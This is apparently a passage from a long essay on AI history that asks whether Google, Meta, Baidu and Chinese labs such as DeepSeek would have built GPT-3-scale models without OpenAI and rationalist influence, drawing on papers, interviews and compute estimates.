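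An ordinary network uses all its parameters on every word, so doubling the parameters doubles the computation. In January 2017 Shazeer, Hinton, Dean, Le and others published a way to avoid this, the *mixture-of-experts layer*. It contains up to thousands of small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each word. Shazeer recalls one expert that specialised in words for cylindrical objects, and Dean recalls another that was good at dates. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, close to GPT-3's 175 billion, but used only a tiny fraction of them on each word. Google has since used the method in its Gemini models.

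### How attention replaced step-by-step reading

The translation system still processed one word at a time. Its networks kept a running summary of the sentence, as a list of numbers, and updated it after each word. They couldn't start on the tenth word without the summary from the ninth, so a chip with thousands of small processors was idle much of the time. By the end of a long sentence, the summary might also retain little about the beginning.

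In June 2017 Shazeer and seven colleagues published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer. Until then, attention had mostly been an addition to step-by-step networks. The transformer kept attention and removed the step-by-step part.

For each word, a transformer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what sort of information would help to interpret the word, the key describes what sort of information the word can supply, and the value is that information. In "The letter never reached the minister because it got lost", the query for "it" should match the key for "letter" better than the key for "minister". The network then adds mostly the value of "letter" to what it has stored about "it". The whole calculation is

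Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V are tables that hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, and d is the length of each key. Multiplying Q by the transposed K gives a score for every pair of words. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing so large that training stalls. The softmax function turns each word's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and multiplying by V gives a weighted average of the values. During training, the network learns which words belong together by adjusting how it computes the queries, keys and values.

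No part of this calculation has to wait for the previous word, so a chip can process a whole sentence in a few large matrix multiplications, the kind of arithmetic that GPUs and TPUs do fastest. In the slides for *Hot Chips Keynote*, Shazeer (2025) lists this as a main advantage of both the transformer and the mixture-of-experts layer, writing that each "runs at MatMul Speed". However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, and the designers had to add a signal for each word's position because attention alone ignores word order. A transformer still writes its output one word at a time, so the speed-up is mainly in training.

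The paper tested the design on translation, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a program's output matches human translations. The larger of two transformers scored 28.4 on English to German, more than two points above the best earlier result, and 41.8 on English to French, a record for a single model. Training it took three and a half days on eight GPUs and about 2.3 × 10^19 operations. The best earlier single models for French had used at least five times as many operations. Even the smaller transformer, which trained for 12 hours, beat every earlier system on English to German.

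GPT-3 later took about 14,000 times as much compute as that larger transformer. Many universities could have afforded the eight GPUs, though perhaps not all the failed designs that came before, so the transformer fits the idea-limited model in this respect. But the idea came from people who wanted faster and better translation. Shazeer told Patel that the idea felt "in the air", although some group still had to do it. Facebook researchers had published another translation network that processed words in parallel a month before the transformer paper.

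### Bigger models for Google's own purposes

By 2015, predicting the next word had become Shazeer's favourite problem. It is easy to state, the web supplies almost unlimited examples, and Shazeer thought a program that did it well enough could do practically anything. The keynote includes slides from 2018 comparing articles about Abraham Lincoln written by two transformers trained on Wikipedia. The model with 33 million parameters described Lincoln as an "American voodoo activist and former alcoholic". The model with 5 billion wrote a fluent biography of a lawyer and president, but got many of the facts wrong. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters.

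Shazeer then calculated that training a much larger model, with 100 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens in a week would take about 10^17 operations a second, more than any ordinary machine could manage. The next slide was "So build a supercomputer". The training run would have used about a fifth of the total compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3 two years later. The slides show that somebody at Google wanted to build something like GPT-3 for reasons unrelated to preventing harm from AI.

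They are not perfectly independent evidence, because one of them credits OpenAI with the method of pretraining a model on general text and then adapting it to many tasks. OpenAI had built on earlier work, including a 2015 paper by Andrew Dai and Le at Google. By 2018 the two labs were borrowing from each other so often that it is hard to say what either would have done alone.

Google trained a series of larger language models. The table compares them with GPT-3, using compute estimates published by Google and OpenAI.

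| Model | Announced | Parameters | Training compute relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | October 2018 | 340 million | less than 1/500 |
| T5 | October 2019 | 11 billion | about 1/10 |
| Meena | January 2020 | 2.6 billion | about 1/3 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | 1 |
| LaMDA | May 2021 | 137 billion | about 1.1 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 540 billion | about 8 |

BERT learned by filling in hidden words in the middle of a passage, using the text on both sides. This made it good at working out what a sentence means, which suited a search company, but poor at writing. In 2019 Google began using it on about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. Running a model on so many searches also gave Google a reason to keep it small. T5 was more general because it treated translation, summarising and answering questions as the same task of turning input text into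 output text.

Google announced Meena, a chatbot, four months before GPT-3 and used about a third of GPT-3's compute to train it. So Google had nearly enough chips for a GPT-3 and was willing to use them on a language model. But it trained a network about one-seventieth the size of GPT-3, going through the same collection of online conversations more than a hundred times. Meena conversed well, whereas GPT-3 could do many tasks from a few written examples. The missing step seems to have been a decision to make one very large, general model.

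Google Brain's system for allocating chips made that decision harder. Each researcher got one credit, and people could pool their credits for a larger project. Shazeer compares this to a universal basic income and thinks it worked quite well, since people could drop a failing project without defending their budget. But anyone who wanted thousands of chips for one experiment had to persuade many colleagues first. At OpenAI, by contrast, Dario Amodei could get ten thousand chips for GPT-3 because a few leaders agreed.

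LaMDA, another conversational model, and PaLM, a general one, both came after GPT-3. PaLM shows that Google could train a model far larger than GPT-3 within two years of seeing it, but it can't show when Google would have tried without that example.

### The people at Google Brain who did worry

Google Brain had some ties to people concerned about AGI, though it is sometimes described as having none. Amodei worked there from 2015 to 2016, and Chris Olah, a former intern of Dean's, worked there until 2018. Both later helped to found Anthropic. In June 2016 they published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Dan Mané, also of Google, and three researchers from elsewhere, including Paul Christiano. They asked, for example, how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase because that is the fastest route, or from covering up a mess instead of cleaning it. The paper helped to make safety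 a normal research topic in machine learning.

This changes little about the technical steps up to 2017. Amodei arrived more than four years after Google Brain began and left within about a year. By then the team had already built its training software, published sequence-to-sequence learning and got its first chips running. Neither Amodei nor Olah co-wrote the papers on mixture-of-experts layers or the transformer. Ng, Dean and Corrado chose the lab's early direction, and Google's advertising business paid for the computers. There is no sign that the three would have chosen differently if LessWrong had never existed.

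Google's interest in AGI is harder to separate from the networks after it bought DeepMind in January 2014. According to Lewis-Kraus, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, believed in 2016 that Google's future depended on something like AGI. DeepMind's founders worked for him by then, so his belief isn't independent evidence. Shazeer's interest in AI is better evidence. When he was in graduate school around 2000, a friend made a New Year's resolution to live to the year 3000 by inventing AI, and Shazeer thought this sounded like a good idea. He joined Google partly to earn enough money to work on AI for as long as he liked. The friend's plan resembles what Yudkowsky was hoping for that same year, but a student could also have got such an idea from Vinge or Kurzweil.

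Rationalist networks may have affected Google more by taking people away from it. Sutskever left for OpenAI at the end of 2015, Amodei followed in 2016 and Olah in 2018. In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford, Sergey Brin (2025) says that OpenAI made a "super smart" bet on the transformer and that people from Google, like Sutskever, went there to do it. Without the networks there might have been no OpenAI to join, and Google would probably have kept at least some of the people most eager to train enormous models. If so, we shouldn't estimate what Google would have done alone only from what it did after they left. But Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer, was at Google throughout and still didn't get the supercomputer run he was asking for in 2018.

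### The chatbot Google would not release

Meena is the strongest evidence that Google would have been slow on its own. Shazeer, who built it with his colleague Daniel De Freitas, predicted in a memo that it could replace Google's search engine and bring in trillions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Android Police reports that Meena's creators also pressed executives to add it to Search and Google Assistant. The executives refused because they thought it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness.

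Their safety concern seems to have been mainly that the chatbot might say something offensive or false. Microsoft had already withdrawn a chatbot called Tay after users got it to post abuse on Twitter. Google also had more to lose than a start-up. It earned most of its money from search advertising, so the memo's prediction that Meena would replace the search engine may have worried some readers. This is a guess about motives, but it would apply to Google with or without the rationalists.

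Dean gave Patel a somewhat different explanation. He said people at Google enjoyed talking to Meena over lunch while they were stuck at home during the pandemic. But they judged it as they would a search engine, which should be right nearly all the time, and it often made things up. In his account, they didn't appreciate how useful a chatbot could be for things nobody would ask a search engine, such as drafting a note to a vet. Dean thinks that taking longer was "not a bad path".

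Brin is more critical of the company. He said at Stanford that Google "for sure messed up" by underinvesting after the transformer paper. By his account, it didn't take the paper very seriously, didn't necessarily invest in scaling up compute, and was "too scared" to bring chatbots to the public because they say dumb things. He said this after the value of chatbots had become clear, when it was easy to call the earlier investment too small, but a founder has little to gain from inventing such a failure.

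Patel asked Shazeer whether Google regretted publishing the transformer. Shazeer, one of the people who knew the technology best, replied that Google probably had to find out how big the opportunity was, and that a company often learns this by watching its competitors. His answer counts against the claim that frontier AI would have come at about the same time anyway, because it suggests that Google needed another company's success to appreciate what it had, even with the chips, the transformer and a working chatbot.

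But that someone else could have been a company other than OpenAI. Shazeer and De Freitas left Google in 2021 and founded Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters and imitations of famous ones. It opened to the public in September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT, and eventually had more than 20 million monthly users, but it struggled to pay for training its own models. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license its technology and rehire Shazeer. He became a leader of Google's Gemini models and then left for OpenAI in June 2026, according to *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* (Chang, 2026).

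So a large company's reluctance could delay a chatbot without stopping the people who wanted to release it. If OpenAI had never existed, Shazeer would have had the same reasons to leave. He was convinced of the value of large language models years before GPT-3, and his record at Google would have impressed investors anyway. But Character.AI's investors had already seen what GPT-3 could do. Without GPT-3, Shazeer might have needed longer to raise enough money to train a competitive model.

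## Facebook AI Research under Yann LeCun

Like Google, Facebook had a very profitable advertising business, an enormous amount of data and excellent researchers. Yann LeCun, who founded Facebook AI Research (FAIR), thought it absurd to worry that AI might wipe out humanity. FAIR is therefore good evidence of what a rich lab would do if nobody in charge took rationalist arguments seriously. It pursued intelligent machines and trained larger and larger networks for its own reasons, but it didn't train a language model as large as GPT-3 until after OpenAI had.

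### Why Zuckerberg wanted a lab

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced the lab in December 2013 at Lake Tahoe, at the annual conference where Hinton had auctioned his company a year earlier. *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab* (2013) describes the lab's aim as using the social network's "massive trove of data". Facebook already used fairly simple machine learning to choose what users saw in their News Feeds. According to Columbia University's *Inside Facebook's artificial intelligence lab*, Zuckerberg was impressed by AI's potential and hired Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, who had worked on the cat experiment at Google Brain, before trying to recruit LeCun. He also tried to buy DeepMind around this time. The Conversation interpreted the lab as a response to Google's use of deep learning in photo search.

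LeCun told the NYU Center for Data Science that he had refused to give up his professorship or leave New York for Facebook, and had suggested other people instead. Facebook let him keep his professorship and stay in New York, and he came to see that Zuckerberg wanted a research lab with "very, very ambitious goals". LeCun's own goals were to create intelligent machines and to understand human intelligence, which he regarded as almost the same problem. He expected Facebook to benefit from this research because it had to work out what interests people, and would eventually need to give each user a "digital best friend" that understood their hopes and desires.

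Two people from Facebook's early history have ties to rationalist networks. Peter Thiel, who funded the Singularity Institute and DeepMind, sat on Facebook's board, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder who left in 2008, became the main donor behind Open Philanthropy. But Zuckerberg controlled the company and LeCun chose the research, and there is no sign that either got the idea for the lab from Thiel or Moskovitz. Judged by who set its direction and paid for its computers, FAIR began about as independent of the rationalist community as a large American lab could.

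LeCun said in the same interview that machines as intelligent as humans were "far away". He said AI researchers had repeatedly thought they had the solution, only to find that they were driving in fog towards a brick wall. This was a reasonable reading of the field's history, but a director who expects several more such obstacles has good reason to fund many smaller experiments rather than use most of the lab's chips on one.

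### What LeCun thinks about doom

LeCun has consistently dismissed the idea that AI gravely threatens humanity. In June 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported that he had called it "preposterously ridiculous". In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal it was "complete B.S.", according to TechSpot. In October 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported that he hadn't changed his mind, and *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he had called effective altruism "super toxic".

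LeCun argued in 2023 that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human nature onto machines, that an AI will run in a data centre with an off switch, and that nobody has to build a system they know to be unsafe. He added that nobody could have explained in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had invented one yet.

LeCun rejects the warnings about human-level AI but shares the goal of building it. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he says there is "no question" in his mind that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain. So a leading researcher could spend decades trying to build such machines, with a large company's money, without first fearing them. This counts against the view that only people influenced by the warnings would have tried to build them.

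### What FAIR built before GPT-3

In November 2015, a month before OpenAI's launch, Tomas Mikolov and two FAIR colleagues published *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, a plan for building general AI. They proposed teaching a machine to communicate in language, starting with simple exercises in an artificial environment and building up to useful work for people. GPT-3 was trained quite differently, on a huge amount of existing text without a teacher or ordered lessons.

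LeCun was closer to the idea behind GPT-3. He had argued for years that machines should learn mostly by *self-supervised learning*, in which a network predicts hidden or future parts of its input. Pretraining a language model to predict the next word is an example. In a 2016 lecture he compared intelligence to a cake, with this kind of learning as the cake itself and reinforcement learning, then fashionable at DeepMind and OpenAI, as the cherry on top.

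But LeCun was trying to make prediction work on video. He told Manyika that he "wasn't particularly interested" in language processing, and that he was surprised by how well simple prediction worked for text. He had hoped that a network trained to predict what happens next in a video would learn that the world is three-dimensional and that objects move independently. He thought a network that could do that could do everything.

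Video turned out to be much harder to predict than text. A language model can assign a probability to every word that might come next because its vocabulary is limited. Nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video, and a network that tries to predict each pixel wastes capacity on unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves. LeCun's answer is to have one network turn each frame into a shorter, more abstract description that omits such details, while another predicts the next description. LeCun therefore had much of the right principle years before GPT-3, but applied it to video.

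FAIR's most widely used product was PyTorch, a free system for building neural networks that it released in January 2017. Google's earlier system, TensorFlow, made programmers describe a whole calculation before running any of it. PyTorch ran each step as the program reached it, which made it much easier to try odd ideas and find mistakes. OpenAI adopted PyTorch as its standard in January 2020, so it benefited from the work of a lab with no rationalist ties. Without rationalist networks, PyTorch would very likely still exist, and anyone who started a lab later could have used it.

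Facebook's researchers also trained models on very large amounts of data. In 2018 they trained an image network on nearly a billion public Instagram photos, using people's hashtags as free but messy labels. This took weeks on hundreds of GPUs. After further training on ImageNet, the network's first guess was right 85.4% of the time, a record at the time. Their speech system, wav2vec 2.0, came out weeks after GPT-3, too soon to be a reaction to it. It learned from about 53,000 hours of unlabelled recordings by picking out the correct version of hidden stretches of sound from among wrong ones. It then needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech to produce usable transcripts.

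Facebook researchers also pursued scale with RoBERTa, a language model they published with University of Washington researchers in July 2019. They kept the design of Google's BERT almost unchanged but used ten times as much text and trained for much longer. RoBERTa matched or beat every model that had come out since BERT, so they concluded that Google had badly undertrained BERT. Training RoBERTa took about eight times as much compute as training BERT, but OpenAI used about 75 times as much compute as RoBERTa to train GPT-3 a year later.

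In April 2020, FAIR released BlenderBot, a chatbot with 9.4 billion parameters, more than three times as many as Google's Meena. Meena wasn't public, so FAIR had judges compare BlenderBot's conversations with those Google had published. Three-quarters of the judges said they would rather have a long conversation with BlenderBot. Its designers acknowledged that scale helped but emphasised the training conversations, which they chose to teach it empathy, knowledge and a consistent personality. The next month, OpenAI showed with GPT-3 that a much larger general model could pick up many skills without separate training for each.

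### After GPT-3

Many researchers were unimpressed by GPT-3 at first. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, an essay from two years later, the blogger Gwern Branwen recalls a consensus that the GPT-3 paper was disappointing, with moderate gains from a model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. Gwern, who is popular among rationalists, was an early believer in scaling and may remember more doubters than there were. But LeCun was certainly one of them, and in October 2020 he compared scaling up language models to building ever higher-flying aeroplanes to reach the Moon.

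The company built very large language models despite LeCun's doubts about them. He had stopped running FAIR day to day in 2018, when he became chief AI scientist, so his doubts weren't decisive.

| Model | Date | Parameters (largest version) | Compared with the best of its day |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | July 2019 | 355 million | among the best at understanding text; much smaller than GPT-2 |
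| BlenderBot | April 2020 | 9.4 billion | preferred to Meena in conversation |
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | 175 billion | about equal to GPT-3; behind Google's PaLM |
| Galactica | November 2022 | 120 billion | better than GPT-3 on some scientific tests |
| LLaMA | February 2023 | 65 billion | close to PaLM; well behind GPT-4, which came out 18 days later |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 405 billion | close to the best from OpenAI and Anthropic |

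OPT-175B was openly a copy of GPT-3. Its designers wanted to match GPT-3's size and performance so that outside researchers could study such a model, and they published the logbook of their training run. The team was strong and had GPT-3 as a guide and nearly a thousand of Nvidia's best chips, but over two months, hardware failures forced it to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 machines. The logbook supports Stein-Perlman's point that labs learn to do large training runs by doing them.

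Galactica was less of a copy. FAIR's parent company, by then renamed Meta, trained it on scientific papers and textbooks. Meta took down the public demo after three days because people had got it to write fluent nonsense in the style of a scientific article. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two weeks later. ChatGPT also made things up, but Meta had presented Galactica as a tool for science, where invented references are much harder to forgive.

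LLaMA built on work at DeepMind, whose researchers had shown in 2022 that most large language models were too big for the amount of text they had been trained on. A FAIR team, working largely in Paris, went further in this direction and trained a 13-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. It beat GPT-3 on most tests at less than a tenth of the size. Llama 3.1, from a product group that Zuckerberg set up after ChatGPT's release, used about 120 times as much training compute as GPT-3, or a little over a third of California's threshold. By early 2024 Zuckerberg was publicly describing general intelligence as Meta's goal.

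OPT-175B and Meta's later models all came after GPT-3, so they show that Meta could build frontier AI but not that it would have done so first.

### Would FAIR have scaled without an example?

GPT-3 doesn't seem to have led Facebook to train its largest language model much earlier than its own trend would suggest. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of Meta's top models has grown sevenfold a year since 2015. At that rate, starting from RoBERTa in July 2019, FAIR would have reached GPT-3's compute in about two and a quarter years, in the autumn of 2021. FAIR finished training OPT-175B a few months later, in January 2022.

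This calculation is very rough. The sevenfold rate includes years when Meta was reacting to OpenAI, and at fourfold a year the date moves to the second half of 2022. Starting from the Instagram network instead of RoBERTa would make the date earlier. The calculation also doesn't show what Facebook would have trained. It could have used all that compute for recognising images, recommending posts or translating between languages, and it was investing in each of these anyway. In October 2020 its researchers published a translation system with about 15 billion parameters that covered 100 languages. Translation was obviously useful on a social network, so nobody needed to believe in AGI to approve a model that large.

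Someone at FAIR could plausibly have moved from such systems to one large general model. Some of the lab's researchers wanted to build general intelligence, some had learned from RoBERTa that longer training improves results, and its chatbot would have improved with scale. But its most famous scientist wanted to work on video, and its chatbot team had just concluded that carefully chosen conversations mattered as well as size. FAIR would probably have built something like GPT-3 eventually, more likely through work on translation or chatbots than through a deliberate decision to pursue text prediction. A delay of two or three years seems more plausible than one of ten, but FAIR's record alone isn't enough to rule out either.

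LeCun's scepticism about language models also has little to do with his scepticism about doom. In a 2022 ZDNET interview, *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he said that approaches like large language models were "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence. In May 2025 he said that we won't get there "by just scaling up LLMs", as Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reports. Someone could share his contempt for talk of extinction and still commit fully to scaling. Before GPT-3, FAIR lacked a leader who believed in scaling, and it isn't obvious that people have to learn this belief from rationalists. Sutskever, for example, had seen for himself what larger networks could do when he helped make AlexNet work.

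### Mistral

In the spring of 2023, Arthur Mensch left DeepMind and two of LLaMA's designers, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, left Meta to found Mistral in Paris. They raised €105 million within weeks, before they had a product. That September they released a 7-billion-parameter model that beat a Meta model almost twice its size. Mistral has no mission to protect the world from AI, and Mensch has dismissed talk of AGI as being about creating God.

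Mistral shows that investors will fund a lab of this kind without a pitch about extinction risk. But they did so half a year after ChatGPT's release, when the commercial case was clear, and co-founder Arthur Mensch had worked on DeepMind's 2022 study of how much text a model needs. Mistral is therefore better evidence of what labs would have been like without rationalist networks than of when they would have appeared. More of them might have had founders who talk about efficiency, customers and European independence and treat safety mainly as a matter of how people use the product.

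### From Llama to Muse

Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, disappointed many developers, and Zuckerberg responded by rebuilding the company's AI work. That June Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of the data-labelling company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, sometimes with very large pay packages, and made Shengjia Zhao, one of ChatGPT's creators, the new organisation's chief scientist. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at FAIR.

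LeCun left at the end of 2025. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left to build *world models*, which predict how an action by a person or robot will change the world, and that he considers large language models a dead end. His new company, AMI Labs, sought about $1 billion, according to *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026). Park Ji-eun (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24 that LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software. Those exceptions are large enough to cast doubt on his view that language models are a dead end. Sutskever also wants new ideas. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him saying that the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

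Meta's new organisation caught up quickly at first. In April 2026, Meta's first model since Llama 4 came fourth on the Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult tests into one score, behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Spark*, 2026). It was also the first model that Meta didn't let people download. In October Meta introduced a larger model, Muse Wonder, as a step towards "personal superintelligence". Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) says that the overhaul began fourteen months earlier and that the company trained the model in a gigawatt-scale data centre. Meta said it had caught up with the frontier (Bell, *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier*, 2026).

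Independent tests suggest otherwise. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) scored Muse Wonder at 44 on a newer version of the index, while its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Anthropic's best public model 65. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), a larger version, Muse Wonder Full, had come first in one of the index's nine tests, but Anthropic and OpenAI models led six of the others.

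Meta's recent history is imperfect evidence of how fast a late starter can catch up. In Manheim's scenario, the richest companies notice that scaling works and pay to reach the frontier within a couple of years. Meta had the money, the chips, more than a decade of research experience and a chief executive determined to win, but about a year and a half after Llama 4 it was still well behind. Meta was chasing rivals that kept improving, which the companies in Manheim's scenario would not be. But it could also read its rivals' papers, study their products and hire their staff, and if nobody had gone first, there would have been no such staff to hire.

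## Baidu, DeepSeek and other Chinese labs

Meta struggled to reach the frontier even after hiring its rivals' staff, while several Chinese companies have got within months of it with far fewer chips. Nobody has shown that rationalists helped to found any of these Chinese companies. Their success would be very strong evidence that rationalist networks were replaceable if they had achieved it independently, but almost all of their work on large language models came after GPT-3, and much of it openly aimed to match what OpenAI had done. The main exception is Baidu, which was scaling up neural networks for speech before OpenAI existed.

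### Baidu's speech recogniser

Robin Li, who runs the Chinese search company Baidu, announced its Institute of Deep Learning in January 2013, a month after Baidu lost the auction for Hinton's company. Andrew Ng, who already believed that scaling up neural networks would improve them, joined as chief scientist in May 2014 and built up a lab in Sunnyvale, California.

The lab worked mainly on speech recognition. Older systems had separate, hand-built parts for tasks such as identifying sounds and looking up pronunciations. In *Deep Speech 2*, Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015) replaced most of these parts with one network that turned a chart of the sound's frequencies into text. Almost the same design worked for English and Mandarin. They trained the English version on 11,940 hours of speech and the Mandarin version on 9,400. A training run took three to five days on up to 16 GPUs and used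 roughly as much compute as Google's larger transformer did two years later.

In English, the system made up to 43% fewer errors than the lab's first one, from a year earlier. On recordings of people reading newspaper sentences, it got 3.6% of the words wrong, compared with 5% for paid human transcribers, though people still did better with most accents and with background noise. The researchers also trained it on different amounts of speech. On their own test recordings, it got 29% of the words wrong with 120 hours, 14% with 1,200 hours, and 8.5% with the full 12,000 or so. They concluded that ten times as much data cuts errors by about 40%, which is very close to a scaling law.

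Dario Amodei worked at the lab for about a year from late 2014. He has said in interviews that he first noticed there that networks kept improving as he made them bigger, gave them more data and trained them longer. He took this lesson to Google and then to OpenAI, where he pushed for GPT-3, so part of the belief in scaling behind GPT-3 came from a Chinese company's speech data. Amodei had ties to effective altruism, but Ng and Li chose the lab's direction, and he could have learned the same lesson there without having heard of AI risk. Three of his co-authors later helped build Nvidia's large language models, and colleagues who stayed at Baidu published a broader study of scaling in 2017.

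Baidu is good evidence that a company without rationalist leaders would pursue scale, but weaker evidence that such a company would have built something like GPT-3. Its first well-known language model, ERNIE, came out in 2019, a few months after Google's BERT, and was about the same size. Baidu didn't announce a language model larger than GPT-3 until December 2021, nineteen months after OpenAI announced GPT-3.

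### Large models after GPT-3

The Chinese government also wanted more AI before GPT-3, and in July 2017 it published a plan to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Even this plan had some connection to rationalist networks. Two months earlier, DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked Go player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". The government would probably have supported AI anyway, but no Chinese organisation trained a language model close to GPT-3's size until after OpenAI had published GPT-3.

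Several then did so quickly.

| Model | Announced | Developer | Parameters | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | April 2021 | Huawei and partners | 200 billion | similar design; less than a fifth of the training compute |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | June 2021 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | 1.75 trillion | ten times the parameters, but used only a small fraction of them on each word |
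| GLM-130B | August 2022 | Tsinghua University and Zhipu | 130 billion | about the same training compute; slightly better on some English tests |

In *PanGu-α*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) wrote that GPT-3 had inspired their choice of design, and they borrowed its method of filtering out low-quality text. They had to work out much of the rest for themselves. GPT-3's training text was mostly English and no existing Chinese collection was large enough, so they reduced nearly 80 terabytes of raw text to 1.1 terabytes. They removed duplicates, advertisements and web pages containing more than three words from a list of 724 "sensitive" words. They trained the model on 2,048 of Huawei's own chips, using software that divided the work among them in five ways at once. The engineering was impressive, but it's hard to know how good the largest model was, because they only tested the versions with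 2.6 and 13 billion parameters on learning tasks from a few examples.

BAAI, a research institute backed by the Beijing city government, started the Wu Dao project a few months after GPT-3 came out. Wu Dao 2.0's enormous size is misleading because the model was a mixture of experts, like Shazeer's 2017 network at Google. Gwern wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that samples from PanGu and Wu Dao had generally been underwhelming.

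The Tsinghua group's GLM-130B was a better model. The group trained it for two months on 768 Nvidia A100 chips and let researchers download it. It learned partly by filling in blanks, a method the group had developed itself, so it was not simply a copy of GPT-3. But the group said it aimed to release a model at least as good as GPT-3, so OpenAI's model was still the target.

These projects show that, by 2021, organisations in China could get the chips, engineers and money for a model as large as GPT-3, but not that any of them was about to build one unprompted.

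### A hedge fund with ten thousand chips

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, is a better candidate for someone who would have started a lab anyway. He studied AI at Zhejiang University, and by 2008 he was convinced that it would change the world. He made his money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund founded in 2015 that uses computers to choose its trades. In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, an interview with Yu Lili (2023), he said the company's stock of GPUs grew from one to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and about 10,000 A100s in 2021. He said trading alone would have needed only a few, and that he bought the rest mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do.

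Few people took him seriously. Fortune (2025) repeats a business partner's memory of a "very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" who wanted to build a 10,000-chip cluster and could say only that it would change the game. The partner thought only giants like ByteDance and Alibaba could do that.

Liang saw the boom coming before ChatGPT, and people often cite these chips as proof, but he didn't see it before GPT-3. He told Yu that AlexNet had convinced insiders like him in 2012, and that the need for a lot of compute became clear when OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. He built the large cluster the following year.

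He also seems to have done little language model work with it at first. At a third of their top speed, 10,000 A100s could have done all the arithmetic for training GPT-3 in about four days. Yet High-Flyer started hiring for its language model project only at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT became popular, and announced the project in April 2023. So for about a year he had the chips to train GPT-3 many times over and a published paper describing how OpenAI had done it, but he waited, even though he wanted to explore the limits of AI. This counts against the view that someone was bound to train a very large language model once the hardware existed.

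Liang told Yu that DeepSeek was "going to do AGI", starting with language models because human thinking may be a language process. He said he probably couldn't find a commercial reason for it. Venture capitalists wanted to see a product too soon, so High-Flyer funded it. ChinaTalk, which translated a second interview, notes in *Deepseek* that the company's mission statement refers to curiosity but not to safety or the stakes for humanity. Fortune (2025) gives a more practical explanation, that High-Flyer moved into a field the government favoured because regulators were putting pressure on trading firms. Both explanations could be true, but regulatory pressure doesn't explain why Liang was buying so many chips in 2021.

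Liang is a counterexample of sorts to Ruthenis's view that AGI labs needed founders who accepted the rationalists' arguments, since neither those arguments nor profit seems to have motivated him much. But he defended his plan to Yu by pointing out that OpenAI's early investors hadn't thought about returns either. By 2023 he had a successful example to follow, which OpenAI's founders had lacked.

### What DeepSeek invented

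In the July 2024 ChinaTalk interview, Liang agreed that most Chinese companies copied the design of Meta's Llama models, and said this was reasonable for anyone who only wanted to build applications. He estimated that China's best labs needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed half of this handicap to worse designs and training methods, and half to less efficient use of data. He thought the real gap was "between originality and imitation".

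DeepSeek's best-known original idea helped to close it. When a transformer writes, it keeps the keys and values of earlier words in memory, so a long conversation takes up a lot of memory on expensive chips. *Multi-head latent attention* stores a compressed version instead and works out what it needs from that. This cut memory use to 5–13% of the usual amount. The idea came from a young researcher who was studying how attention methods had evolved, and a team then spent months getting it to work. One AI researcher told Yu that most companies would have rejected such a proposal at the outset.

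DeepSeek combined this with a refinement of Google's mixture-of-experts layer in V3, a model it released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion on each token, because each layer uses only eight of its 256 small experts. DeepSeek also saved time by doing much of the arithmetic with less precise, 8-bit numbers. The final training run took less than two months on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had modified to comply with American export rules. Renting them would have cost about $5.6 million. This figure, which newspapers often gave as the cost of the model, excludes salaries, failed experiments and the price of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took 3.4 × 10^24 operations, about eleven times as many as GPT-3 and a sixth as many as GPT-4.

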